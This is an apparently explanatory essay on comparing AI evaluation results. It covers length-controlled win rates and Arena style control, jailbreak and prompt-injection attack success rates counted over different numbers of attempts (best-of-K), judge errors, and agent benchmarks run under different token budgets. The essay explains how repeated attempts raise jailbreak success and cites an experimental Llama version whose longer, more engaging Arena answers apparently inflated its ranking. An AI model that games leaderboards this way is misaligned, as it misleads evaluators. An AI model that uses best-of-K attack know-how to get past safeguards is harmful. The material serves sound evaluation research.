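Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, question whether judges prefer longer answers for their length alone. They repeated GPT-4's answers three times, which made them longer but no more informative, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with unrelated detail also lost. But answers prompted to cover the question thoroughly beat GPT-4's ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mostly because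 longer answers tend to contain more information. If so, fully adjusting for length removes a difference that many users would care about, much as adjusting for smoking removed a real benefit of education in the simulation by Smit and colleagues.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless want comparisons at similar lengths, so their version of the benchmark includes reference answers of several lengths and matches each of the model's answers with one about as long. Matching needs no extrapolation, but it compares terse models with terse references and wordy models with wordy ones, whereas the regression estimates how each model would do at the baseline's length. The two estimands are the same only if the difference in length is all that matters, as the regression assumes. Two papers could therefore both describe their win rates as controlled for length but estimate different quantities, just as two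 diet studies can both adjust for energy but replace different foods.

Users who have time to read and want the best answer need something close to the raw win rate from a trustworthy judge. Developers need the length-adjusted win rate to tell whether new training improved a model or just made it wordier.

### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena, which is now called Arena, has a similar correction for human votes. Its ordinary scores come from a *Bradley–Terry* model, a logistic regression in which each model has a strength β and the log-odds that A beats B are β_A − β_B. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, describes how *style control* adds four terms to this regression. They cover length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the variable is

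(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. The division makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure before rescaling, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A coefficient of 0.249 means that one unit of the rescaled length variable turns an even contest into a 56% chance of winning. That is a modest advantage, but many models were close together, so the rankings changed considerably:

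| Model | Ordinary rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus could truthfully be 16th, 14th, 10th or 8th, and the last three ranks all control for some aspect of style.

Style control uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. A model that writes only long answers is therefore less of a problem for style control, because the effect of length can be estimated from other models' contests. But style control assumes that length helps every model equally.

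LMSYS calls length a confounder and Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, although their regressions treat it in much the same way. The label matters if a reviewer follows Ortega and colleagues' advice to choose the result that adjusts for the most confounders and no mediators. The reviewer would choose the style-controlled score under LMSYS's description and the ordinary score under Dubois and colleagues'. Length is a mediator on Arena too, in the sense used here, because it is a consequence of which model answers. LMSYS acknowledges that length may be correlated with quality, and gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make an answer both longer and better.

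### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Adjustment became more common and covered more features. In 2025 Arena tried also adjusting for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer, as classified by another model. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The experimental Llama was already controversial. It came second on Arena's ordinary ranking but fifth with style control, according to The Decoder, and Arena published over 2,000 of its contests. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that its answers in these contests were longer and more engaging than those of the version Meta released to the public. Style control can reduce such a version's advantage, but the score is still for a model that the public could not use.

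Arena does not apply the same adjustment to every leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the leaderboard for models with web search went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores by default, because style affects votes about search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena added two further terms to several leaderboards, including the one for search. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation. These corrections are easier to defend than the one for length, since an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. But scores from before and after May 2026 may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

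Arena has also added rankings that depend less on votes about whole answers. Its *Product Changelog* lists one for factual accuracy and another, AutoEvals, in which models trained on millions of Arena preferences judge the answers. These models can learn people's preference for long answers from the votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control in the method for a rival leaderboard.

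Researchers who develop training methods still use AlpacaEval, and some report both raw and length-controlled win rates. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives both for four models, and its new method improved the length-controlled rate for two of them. When papers report both, a reviewer can pool each scale separately. LMSYS released the votes, style measurements and code for Arena's 2024 analysis, so a reviewer can also refit those scores with whichever terms the question requires.

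## Attack success rates counted over different numbers of attempts

The number of attempts affects an attack success rate more directly than answer length affects a win rate, which depends on length only through the judge's preferences. A tester who tries each harmful request a hundred times has a hundred chances to record a success. Some published tests allow one attempt per request and others allow hundreds or thousands, but testers call the result an attack success rate either way.

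### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, who presented their argument as a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, treat an attack success rate as an estimate. Four choices determine its estimand:

- the population of harmful requests that the test requests stand for
- the conditions, such as the model's settings and what the tester is able to change
- the criterion for success
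- the rule for combining several attempts at one request into a single verdict.

The name is misleading, because the rate is usually the share of *requests* that succeeded and not the share of attacks.

Test conditions alone can make a large difference. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares it with the earlier Opus 4.8 in a test without safeguards. The attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 when the models reasoned at length before answering, and from 17.8% to 4.30% without that reasoning. The drop is about 28 percentage points with the reasoning and 14 without it, so a reviewer who pooled "the effect of upgrading to Opus 5" would need to know which setting each tester used.

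Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* requires the two estimands to be worth comparing, so that a difference between them would support the claim in question. *Measurement validity* requires each rate to estimate its own estimand accurately. A comparison can meet either condition and fail the other. For example, if two testers use flawless judges but different numbers of attempts, their rates are valid but the comparison is incoherent.

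The requests can also make a measurement invalid. Chu and colleagues (2024) reported that "political activities", which OpenAI's policy restricted, had the highest success rate of any category on two OpenAI models, at over 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category against the policy. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly harmless. Many only asked whether the model *could* help with a campaign. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

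### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

best-of-K rate for one request = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If a request succeeds with probability p = 0.01 on each try, the probability that it succeeds at least once in K = 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98.

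It is tempting to put a published one-shot average into this formula, but that works only if every request has the same p. Here are three imaginary sets of requests that all have a one-shot rate of 20%:

| Set of requests | One-shot | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every request succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 89% | about 100% |
| Half succeed 40% of the time, half never | 20% | 50% | 50% |
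| A fifth always succeed, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Extra attempts raise the success rate most when successes are spread evenly across requests. The first and last rows show the extremes. If the average one-shot rate is a, the best-of-K rate can be anything from a to 1 − (1 − a)^K.

Real models fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Putting 4.7% into the formula gives a fairly close 38% for ten attempts, but a far too high 99% for a hundred. Some of the test cases must have been much harder than others.

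The gap between the two kinds of rate also makes companies' figures hard to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an average of 3.77% of attempts succeeded against one version of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, but that rate counts success within 15 attempts. An average of 3.77% per attempt could mean anything from 3.77% to 44% within 15, so the lower figure doesn't show that the OpenAI model is safer. The tests also used different scenarios, so these two numbers couldn't settle the comparison even if both counted attempts in the same way.

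Rankings of attack methods can reverse as the number of attempts, K, grows. Suppose method A always succeeds on a fifth of requests and never on the rest, while method B has a 5% chance of success per attempt on every request. A leads by 20% to 5% after one attempt, but B leads by about 40% to 20% after ten. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which the method with the lower one-attempt rate was ahead by the 15th attempt.

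### Predicting the rate for more attempts

Feng and colleagues offer a way to estimate a best-of-K rate from fewer attempts. The tester records how many attempts succeeded on each request, then fits a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how p varies from one request to another. If n is the number of attempts already made and N is the number of interest, then

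rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n / N)^α

where α is one of the curve's two parameters. For example, suppose 60% of requests have succeeded at least once within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The other 40% shrinks by a factor of (100 / 1,000)^0.3, or about a half, so the predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 80%. A small α means that many requests have a p very close to zero, and further attempts then help only slowly.

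Feng and colleagues tried this on 12 combinations of method, model and judge, with 159 requests. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They also tested a simpler approach, which puts each request's observed success rate into the best-of-K formula and averages the results, and its average error was 12.04 points. The simpler approach treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unable to succeed, but a request with a p of 0.5% will often fail 100 times in a row and almost certainly succeed within 1,000.

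So the conversion is possible with success counts for each request, but not with a single average. It still assumes that the beta distribution describes the data reasonably well, and the fitted curve applies only to that method, model, judge and set of requests.

### Published comparisons that mix the two

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own method with an established one on a Llama 2 model. Their method had a success rate of 0.89 and the established one 0.31, and they concluded that theirs was more effective. However, they had sampled 392 answers to each request with their own method and given the judge the one that a scoring model rated highest, but had generated only one answer to each request with the established method.

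The 0.89 is therefore roughly a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. If 89% of requests succeed within 392 attempts, the average one-shot rate could be anything from below 1% to 89%, depending on how p varies. Since 0.31 is well within that range, we cannot tell from the two published numbers which method works better on a single try. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting a success on any of 392 of the 500 intermediate versions of each request that the established method went through.

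They also reran part of the experiment. For the larger of the two Llama 2 chat models they tested, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the answers more random. With more randomness, many requests succeeded less often, while others went from practically never succeeding to succeeding occasionally. These changes largely cancelled out in the one-shot average, but they raised the best-of-49 rate because increasing p from near zero to even a small value makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely. Huang and colleagues had described certain settings as making models more vulnerable, which is mostly true only of the best-of-K estimand.

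In a second example, the baseline had fewer attempts than the methods compared with it. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per request but tried the plain requests only once. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same 160 plain requests 50 attempts each, at a setting that makes answers very random, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the first study, the best of the 17 methods had scored 88% and most had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent advantage of elaborate methods over plain requests may have come from the extra attempts.

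Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found something similar with 50 other requests. One version of Llama 2 complied with none of the plain requests when asked once. When asked 100 times, it complied at least once with 50% of them, according to the strictest of three automatic judges. They also compared two methods on another model. Under the original rules, the first method had a success rate of 64% and the second 32%. When both could produce at most five answers per request, the rates were 16% and 66%. This change also cut the first method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of attempts does not explain the whole reversal. They did not repeat the experiments and claim no statistical significance.

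Such mismatches are hard to spot because papers use the same term for different measures. Chouldechova and colleagues note that some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one variant of a method works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best variant. If one variant works on 40 of 100 requests and a second works on a different 40, the first definition gives 80% and the second gives 40%.

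### Errors by the judge

Two rates can also differ because the judge makes different mistakes. Let α now stand for the true success rate. The judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures (the false positive rate). For one attempt per request,

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can seem different. Both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. These error rates fit their example:

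| System | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |

B seems clearly less safe, although the only difference is that the judge is readier to call B's answers harmful. It is not enough to know that a judge is equally accurate on both systems. If a tester has measured both error rates for each system, the formula can be turned round:

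α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 for both. Testers rarely report a judge's error rates separately for each system, so readers usually can't do this calculation.

The choice of judge can change how models and attack methods rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results in which a judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one method ranked first of eight, at 96.0%, when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but last, at 2.7%, when the judge was a language model that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such a disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, because the two may be using different definitions of success.

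Repeated attempts make false positives much more serious. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its answers as successes, at random. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that after 50 attempts per request, 39.5% of requests will have at least one false success. After 392 attempts, the figure is 98%, the same as for a model that really complies 1% of the time. A judge that is good enough for a one-shot test may therefore be useless for a best-of-392 test.

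This may explain some of the results for repeated plain requests. When Nguyen and colleagues asked 100 times, the success rate was 100% with the refusal-phrase judge, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with the language model. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated the rate at about 42%. That is still far above the 0% for a single attempt, so the judge's mistakes probably do not explain most of the increase.

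### What a test with no successes shows

As models improve, more tests end with few successes or none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such results are worth. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n:

| True rate of harmful answers | No harm in 520 trials | No harm in 2,100 trials | No harm in 10,000 trials |
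| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | about 0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The first two sizes are those of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the largest test suite Kaur examined. A clean result on AdvBench is good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against 0.01%. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. For 520 trials, it is 0.57%, or about one in 174. In its article on Opus 5, The Decoder reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser-agent scenarios. If those scenarios were independent and representative, the upper limit would be 2.3%.

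These limits are for a single attempt. If every request had a 0.57% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, 44% of requests would produce one within 100 attempts. A test that tries 520 requests once each and finds no harmful answers is therefore compatible with a best-of-100 rate as high as 44%.

Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than putting a limit on the rate of one. According to Kaur, a tester needs about 3,679 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520, the chance is 22.6%.

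Meta-analysis can compensate for small samples if the tests have the same estimand and their requests are independent. Under those conditions, pooling three tests with 520, 400 and 313 requests and no successes would lower the upper limit to 0.24%. But the requests may not be independent. Kaur measured how similar the prompts in two popular suites are, and describes the suites as partly redundant. Requests written from the same template are also likely to succeed or fail together. If each template produced 25 requests whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests would provide only about as much information as 153 independent ones. The standard weights also fail when a test has no successes, because the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and therefore an infinite weight.

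Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur notes that the model had answered each prompt five times, which makes 1,640 responses. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response could be anything from 0.24% to 1.2%, because the report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 20 to the four flagged prompts. When an expert makes a hundred attempts and adapts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial.

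### The case for counting many attempts

Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of Chouldechova and colleagues, but other researchers defend parts of the practice they criticise. Feng and colleagues argue that the success rate over many attempts measures risk more faithfully, since attackers can automate thousands of tries and need only one to work. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls reporting the attacker's best case "one valid threat model", but recommends also reporting how success varies across the variants an attacker might use.

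These are good reasons to choose a best-of-K estimand with a large K, but they don't justify comparing it with a one-shot rate. A large K also isn't right for every purpose. The one-shot rate is more useful for estimating how often an ordinary user who asks once will get a harmful answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliable an attack is by counting a request only if *all* K attempts succeed. If p is 0.2 for every request, the best-of-10 rate is 89% and the all-of-10 rate is about one in ten million.

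Kaur agrees with the criticisms of these comparisons but calls it "an overcorrection" to conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless. For example, a clean result on 520 requests is nearly 14 times as likely if the true harm rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. Kaur defends individual tests that state their limits, but does not answer the objection to mismatched comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that aim only to find vulnerabilities from that objection. One confirmed success proves that a failure is possible, however many attempts it took.

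### Checks and corrections

Most of the dietary checks work here with little change. A reviewer can state the estimand in advance, such as the share of a given set of requests that succeed within ten attempts. The reviewer can record the number of attempts, the conditions and the judge for each result, and pool only results that match. The check for consistent units matters because K may be the number of answers, searches or whole campaigns. Effort can differ even when the number of answers is the same, since some methods use other models to prepare each attempt. The check on whether a change is possible becomes a check on whether an attacker could make that many attempts. A best-of-1,000 rate has little relevance to a service that blocks an account after 20 suspicious requests.

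The dietary checklist has no question about errors in measuring the outcome, but a reviewer of attack success rates needs one. It should cover the judge's true and false positive rates on each system, and evidence that the judge remains reliable when it has K answers to choose from. The reviewer should also look for a baseline of plain requests with the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this alongside a single-attempt baseline.

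If the papers used different values of K, grouping them by K is possible as long as they state it. Converting them to a common K usually requires a log of every attempt. Suppose a request succeeded on c of n independent attempts. The best-of-K rate for any K up to n is then

1 − (number of ways to choose K of the n − c failures) / (number of ways to choose K of the n attempts)

If a request has 2 successes in 10 attempts, its best-of-5 rate is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. Averaging these rates over all requests gives the rate for the whole set. If each attempt builds on the one before, the order matters, so the tester has to count how many requests had succeeded by the Kth attempt.

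Many testers stop at the first success to save money. A record of which attempt succeeded is enough to calculate the rate for a smaller K, but not to apply a stricter judge. If the stricter judge rejects the answer that ended the run, nobody knows whether a later attempt would have passed. To apply a different judge, a reader needs a log of the answers themselves, ideally from a run that did not stop early. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates by number of attempts, by type of software and with or without safeguards. In one setting without safeguards, the rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With this breakdown, a reader can match another paper's K without the raw logs, but cannot change the judge.

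Chouldechova and colleagues say that incoherent comparisons and invalid measurements usually cannot be corrected afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records. They ran new experiments for their own case study because reanalysing logged data was not enough.

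## Agent benchmarks run with different token budgets

A larger token budget gives an agent more chances to recover from mistakes. If the evaluator stops the agent early, tasks it would have solved with more tokens count as failures. A reviewer pooling these results needs to know how much the budget changes scores and whether they can correct for it.

### The Institute's study of June 2026

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published a study that varied the budget and kept the rest of the setup the same. They tested six models, three from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), on five benchmarks:

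- TerminalBench 2.0, tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer
- SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath, very hard maths problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions from many fields
- HealthBench Hard, medical conversations scored against criteria that doctors wrote.

They used up to 100 tasks from each benchmark and capped each run at between 5 and 30 million tokens. They also reused AISI's earlier data on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One has 71 short hacking exercises with a cap of 50 million tokens, and the other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network with a cap of up to 100 million. Twelve models were tested on at least one of the seven benchmarks.

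Each model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In the no-feedback condition, the software replied only that it had saved the answer. In the feedback condition, it told the model whether the answer was right (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Each model had five runs per task in each condition. All cybersecurity runs had feedback. To stop unproductive runs, a second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

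### Success curves and early stopping

McFadyen and colleagues report results as a *cumulative success curve*. For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if any submission was correct and 0 if none was, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. Then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the success curve S(t) is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. For example, suppose three runs succeed after 0.4, 3 and 8 million tokens and a fourth never does. The curve is at 25% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% for 5 million and 75% for 10 million. A single set of runs with a high cap therefore gives the score at every lower cap, as long as the models would have behaved in the same way under the lower one.

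A score at a low token cap is like the result of a medical study that follows its patients for only two years. The researchers don't know whether patients who were still well at the end fell ill later. Statisticians call the observations of these patients *right-censored*. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats agent runs that hit a step limit as right-censored, because the evaluator fixed the limit in advance, regardless of how the agent was doing. An ordinary benchmark score counts these runs as failures.

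A low token cap mainly misses successes on long tasks, much as a two-year study mainly misses diseases that develop slowly. AISI found that if one task takes a skilled person ten times as long as another, an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens for it, though individual tasks vary a lot. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the token budget reaches the cap.

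However, many failed runs are not censored. In the no-feedback condition, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 2% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out of tokens. A higher cap would not have helped the runs that ended in repetition. A flat curve can therefore mean that the stopping rule ended a search that a different harness might have continued.

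A curve can also flatten because the remaining tasks are faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version McFadyen and colleagues used. After repairs to the scoring software, pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%. The software had often been rejecting valid solutions, a problem that a larger token budget could not have fixed.

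The success curve never falls, because a run counts as a success once the model gives a correct answer, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. This scoring is lenient in the no-feedback condition, where the model doesn't know which of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in that condition, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench.

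### Why one conversion factor does not work

The table gives the average gain from the typical budget in published evaluations to the largest budget in the study. Where published budgets cover a range, the gain is measured from the top of the range. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
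| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The figures after ± appear to be standard deviations across the twelve combinations of model and feedback condition, because combining the separate results for the two conditions gives the same values. They measure how much the gain varies between models, which is what matters for a conversion.

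Suppose a reviewer wants to convert a FrontierMath score of 30% at 1 million tokens into a score at 10 million. Adding the average gain gives 41.7%. But a model one standard deviation below the average would really score about 31%, and a model one standard deviation above it about 53%. The reviewer could allow for this by adding the variance of the gain to the variance of the score. If the original standard error was 4 points, the new one would be

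√(4² + 11.0²) = 11.7 points

and the study would lose 88% of its weight in a fixed-effect meta-analysis. Even that assumes the model resembles the six in the study. The FrontierMath figures are also rough in themselves, because McFadyen and colleagues used only twelve of its problems, and one problem is worth 8.3 points.

The conversion is easy for HealthBench because the scores hardly change. A reviewer could reasonably pool HealthBench scores from different budgets above 16,000 tokens if the evaluations were otherwise alike. The same may be true of SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens.

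TerminalBench looks similarly insensitive in the fourth column because its budget rose by only 37%. For each tenfold increase in budget, its scores rise faster than those on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. AISI's summary of the research reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This is probably a relative increase, not 25 points, because AISI also gives 22% for Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain over a much wider budget range was only 11.9 points. TerminalBench can therefore show either little headroom or an improvement of about 25%, depending on the starting budget.

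### Trends measured at a fixed cap

Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, though not on every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rises once the model begins to solve tasks, and correlated this slope with the model's release date. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the hacking exercises and 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Where newer models gain more, a fixed token cap understates their ability more than it understates that of older models, which makes progress look slower.

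AISI's estimates of cyber *time horizons* show how much the token budget can matter. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon at the same limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

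AISI deliberately kept the limit low so that results would stay comparable over time. It also found that without the limit, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. These are good reasons, but the estimated trend still depends on the limit chosen, even when every model faces the same one. For models released over the past year, AISI later estimated that the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

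The usual robustness checks would not reveal this. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, because every model still had the same cap.

Here is an invented example with two models released a year apart:

| Budget | Older model's horizon | Newer model's horizon | Growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 million tokens for both | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 6 times | 4.6 months |
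| 50 million tokens for both | 40 minutes | 14 hours | 21 times | 2.7 months |
| 2.5 million for the older, 50 million for the newer | 20 minutes | 14 hours | 42 times | 2.2 months |

The first two rows are both valid estimates of progress, one with a small token budget and one with a large budget. The third row mixes the two budgets and shows faster progress than either. A reviewer who collects results from different years could easily make this mistake, because evaluators have been raising their token limits. For example, the research group Epoch AI raised its limit on FrontierMath from 100,000 tokens to 1 million during 2025.

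The newer model's figures in the example are AISI's rough estimates for the best current models. The 14-hour figure is particularly uncertain and is probably an extrapolation, because when AISI described the suite, its longest task was 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more.

### Repeated submission

The rule about how many answers a model may submit can matter more than the number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared the success rate on a model's first submission with the highest rate it reached through further submissions in the same run:

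| Benchmark | Average gain (points) | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

A reviewer can't add these gains to the gains from larger budgets, because both come from the same runs and a larger budget is partly useful because it allows more submissions. (The HealthBench figure is also on a different scale. Here an answer counts as a success if it scores above 0.38, the median.)

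High-budget scores may not be comparable even when extra tokens barely change the result, and SWE-Bench Pro is the clearest example. Raising its token budget from 16 million to 30 million adds only 0.3 points, but allowing several submissions instead of one could add 14 points with the same model and token cap. Published evaluations that state a submission rule usually allow only one.

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether it was right is fairly realistic for software, since programmers can run tests. Someone who asks a model an expert-level question usually has no such check, so the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is less relevant to ordinary use.

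### Converting turns and minutes into tokens

Evaluators of SWE-Bench Pro typically limit agents to between 50 and 250 turns, and TerminalBench has a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to tokens using the token counts from their own runs. They averaged the counts for each model, then took the median across models. The resulting limits were about 473,000 to 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro and about 900,000 to 7.3 million for TerminalBench.

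The method assumes that other evaluators' agents would use tokens at the same rate as AISI's, which is a strong assumption when converting turn limits to tokens. The 250-turn limit is five times the 50-turn limit, but it converts to 34 times as many tokens. Much of this is probably because an agent rereads its earlier work at every turn, and the total counts those tokens each time. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, an agent has processed about 1.3 million tokens after 50 turns and 31 million after 250, or about 25 times as many. A harness that shortens the history sooner would use far fewer tokens over the same number of turns.

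Under a time limit, an agent's score also depends on how fast the harness and the company's servers are. On the repaired version of TerminalBench, Buchanan and colleagues compared two harnesses, Codex and Terminus-2, with the same models. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex. When the agents had up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points, so most of Codex's advantage came from speed. Under the standard limits, more than half of all failed runs had run out of time, and the share ranged from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code.

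A time limit also covers work that uses no tokens. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to complete scientific tasks with specialist software. They limited time rather than tokens because running code took up most of each run, and a token limit would not have restricted it. An agent waiting for a program to finish uses up its minutes but hardly any tokens, so no single rate for converting minutes to tokens can suit every task.

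McFadyen and colleagues use their converted figures only as reference points, which seems right. Their TerminalBench figure of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit, so it is a reference point for unusually long tasks. The median limit is 15 minutes. For most tasks, the published limit therefore allows far fewer tokens, and the gain from removing it could be well above 1.3 points.

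Even limits stated in tokens can be ambiguous. For Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues describe the typical budget of 64,000 tokens as total tokens in one place and as output tokens in another. They use output tokens in their appendix, where they give the original source. If that is correct, the equivalent total is higher than 64,000, because it also includes the tokens the model reads. The 11.9-point gain would be measured from too low a point on the curve, making it somewhat too large. The error may be small for a model that answers a short question once, but it grows if the model rereads a series of earlier answers.

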